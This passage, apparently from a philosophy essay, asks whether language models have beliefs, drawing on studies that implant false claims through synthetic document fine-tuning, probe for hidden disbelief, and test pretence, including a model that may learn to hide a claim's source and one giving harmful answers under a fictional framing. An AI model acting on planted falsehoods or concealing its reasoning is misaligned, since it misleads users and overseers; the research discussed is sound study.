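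Suppose the model is asked whether Victor has kidney disease, and it assigns 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.25 to other replies, such as advice to see a doctor. Its credence is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Using 0.60 as the credence would count the other replies against the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases such as "I am quite sure" out of the assent so that they can ask separately whether a model's expressed confidence matches its credence.

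The formula gives a number for any model that assigns some probability to assent or dissent, whether or not the model believes anything. Hofweber and colleagues present it as a measure of the strength of belief on the assumption that the model has beliefs. But it applies equally to a pre-trained model, which by their own argument has none, and even to an archive of letters. If 100 letters reply to a question, and 60 agree, 15 disagree and 25 change the subject, the archive has a "credence" of 0.80. A number calculated from one question also doesn't show whether the state behind the answer affects anything else, which Smolin and Wilder's other fifteen prompts were meant to test.

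### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

In the kidney study, the models' opinions came from their ordinary training. Researchers can also give a model a particular false opinion and see how far its effects spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

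They compared it with putting a persuasive statement of the claim in the prompt and with mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights to replace one association, such as "350°F", with another. The claims ranged from plausible news events, through subtle errors (Slocum and colleagues' example is that children dream in black and white), to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

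To test how widely a model used a claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim without stating it, such as programming a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out differently, so the false temperature should affect the estimate. Both the prompted models and the ones trained on documents used most of the claims in such tasks, while mechanistic editing largely failed to produce this effect. The trained models also gave answers that fitted the false claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were in English.

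When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas the trained ones usually kept it unless it was obviously false. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it really believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, had up to 1,200 tokens to question a claim, it changed its position while reasoning at most about 10% of the time.

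Some models behaved inconsistently. One that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A functionalist can say that this model believes the law in some respects and not in others, and could describe Irene the same way if she insured her holiday against cancellation.

### Resistance to challenge and response to evidence

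Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a sign of belief, but Helton and Flores say that beliefs must be able to change in response to evidence. The two ideas are compatible if the challenge is weak. A cook who had read thousands of recipes recommending 450°F might reasonably keep her opinion after one argument with a stranger. But if the model kept the claim whatever the evidence, its resistance would count against belief on Helton's view.

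The way the models acquired the claims is harder to explain as a response to evidence. Slocum and colleagues added a warning to every document that its content was false and meant to mislead language models. The warning weakened the models' acceptance of obviously false claims but had little or no effect on their acceptance of more plausible ones. The models could recognise that the documents were untrustworthy when asked directly. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all also made no difference. A person who came to believe whatever she read often enough, even under the heading "this is false", would not be responding rationally to evidence. But Helton and Flores require only the capacity to respond rationally, and a model might still have that capacity when it reads new evidence in a conversation.

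### Looking for hidden disbelief

A model might repeat a claim and act on it while still representing it internally as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except when the claim was obviously false. The results were similar for prompted models, yet those models readily abandoned the claims under pressure. So when such a probe classifies a claim as true, this doesn't establish that the model has a belief that will survive a challenge.

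For their stricter test, they implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing, then repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the false events dated after the model's ordinary training data ended and on three of the five dated shortly before.

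Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe may separate implanted claims from genuine knowledge even if the model doesn't disbelieve what was implanted. The synthetic documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. It also responded to signs that a statement was hypothetical. Sensitivity to hypotheticals would matter more for the question of belief, because a functionalist would not expect someone to reason from a hypothesis as they would from a belief.

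### Belief and pretence

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes how a model can pass tests like these just by pretending. Its author trained a model on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling and tested it with four measures from earlier research. The author then told an ordinary model to pretend that the claim was true, and it scored 100% on all four measures, better than the trained model.

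Slocum and colleagues found that models that were pretending did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise their own reasoning. The honey experiment had already combined the instruction to pretend with similar challenges, and scores stayed at or near 100%. How a prompt asks for scrutiny may therefore affect whether the scrutiny exposes a pretence.

As O'Brien pointed out about the child playing elephant, someone who acts out a claim need not take it to be true. One can tell pretence from belief by looking for a situation in which acting out the claim would do real harm. Van Leeuwen stopped fighting imaginary monsters when his friend was really stuck in the mud. A companion test to the honey experiment used the dangerous falsehood that bleach is a good sports drink. A model that was only pretending might drop the claim if a user was about to drink bleach, while a model that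 believed it would have no reason to.

The results did not follow this pattern, though a reader of the post suggested that the trained model might not have learned the claim well. The author also found that another model, R1, gave harmful answers in a scenario that it described as fictional in its reasoning. A model that drops a claim when someone might get hurt was probably pretending, but a model that keeps the claim may be pretending too.

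Slocum and colleagues found a clearer difference in whether the effects of training lasted. In one variant, they trained a model on chats with an instruction saying that the claim was false but that the model had to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer answered as if the claim were true. The same false content affected the model's answers only in a particular setting, and Van Leeuwen uses this kind of dependence on setting to distinguish imagining from belief.

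In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) produced a state that is harder to classify. They tried to train one model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew, rather than training a new model for each falsehood. They trained it on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in the marked part before each document, and then tested it on claims it had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source.

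On simple questions, this happened in 9% of the original model's answers, in 65% after training on 100 claims, and in 86% after training on 10,000. But when a user repeatedly objected, the model kept the claim less often than models trained on that claim alone. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, but warn that this might only teach it to hide where the claim came from.

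They therefore examined its activations with a method that translates them into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false claim from the prompt, but not when the trained model did. This suggests that the trained model wasn't representing the claim as false while acting on it, though the method may not detect every form of disbelief.

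If someone removes the claim from the prompt, the model stops acting on it, which makes the state look like an imagining. But Smolin and Wilder's distinction between a model and a single conversation suggests that the state could instead be a belief held within one conversation. The claim might be available there for reasoning on any subject, as a belief would be. The model's weights would contain only a disposition to acquire such beliefs from a prompt.

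### What a normativist must say about the cakes

Slocum and colleagues chose the claim about cakes because it was false, so this part of the training did not reward truth. If the model uses the claim widely enough, a functionalist can say that the model falsely believes it. Whether a normativist would agree depends on the model's other training.

If the model had only learned to predict text, Hofweber and colleagues would apply the data-fitting argument. The synthetic documents are more text to predict, and a state that represents cakes as baking at 450°F helps the model predict them. On their view, that state is false but not defective, so it is not a belief, even if the model uses it to program ovens and plan budgets.

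But Slocum and colleagues started with a model that its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. If that training rewarded truth, it may have given the states behind the model's answers the function of being true. The new state could then have this function too, even though nobody rewarded it for being true. Papineau explains new honeybee dances in a similar way. If an uncle lies to a child about baking, the child has a false belief whatever the uncle's motives, and a normativist could say the same about the model.

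This works only if the documents changed the system that had acquired the truth standard. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training a model under an instruction to pretend instead changes a part of it that handles role-play. A claim stored there might be false without being defective, like Daniel's daydream about being head chef.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model could acquire a truth standard because people chose its training text for being true. This suggestion also faces a problem, because Slocum and colleagues chose text for asserting something false. If the purpose behind the choice determines the standard, a state that represents the temperature as 450°F is doing what it is supposed to do, and one that represented it as 350°F would be defective.

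Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the training was meant to make the model *believe* the claim, and that a belief is subject to truth whatever the purpose of producing it. But this reply assumes that the model could already have beliefs. If having beliefs requires a truth standard, and only selection for truth can supply one, then training on false documents can't have given the model that ability.

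### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" for discussing what language models do without first settling whether they have beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the same way interpretivists define belief. Interpretivists claim that their definition says what belief is, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what a new word means. Congdon's example is that Claude, Anthropic's chat model, seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare. Someone can accept this whether or not they think Claude has real beliefs.

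Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that capable models have quasi-beliefs about kidney patients, and many of Slocum and colleagues' models seem to quasi-believe the claims they learned from the documents. But the term "quasi-belief" doesn't remove the difficulty about pretence. Someone who looks only at the answers to four tests might attribute a quasi-belief about honey to the model that was told to pretend. To decide whether that is right, one needs to know how the model would behave more generally, including without the instruction to pretend.

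Even complete knowledge of behaviour would leave the normativist's question open. Hofweber and colleagues' two identical networks, trained on the same text chosen for different reasons, would answer every prompt the same way. Predicting their behaviour could not reveal that only one was a candidate for having beliefs. For an interpretivist, that is a reason to doubt that the difference matters to belief. A normativist can reply that the thermometer and the glass ornament differ in the same hidden way. Other philosophers think conscious experience is part of what makes someone a believer, and behaviour might not settle that either.

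Quasi-belief may be enough for many practical purposes. If a model trained on the cake documents writes recipes, programs ovens and estimates budgets as if cakes bake at 450°F, an engineer can use that quasi-belief to predict how it will program the next oven. But Smolin and Wilder point out that deception involves *knowingly* misleading someone. If the same model told a user that cakes bake at 350°F, the statement would be true but would conflict with the model's quasi-belief. Whether the model had tried to deceive the user would depend partly on whether it really believed the 450°F figure.
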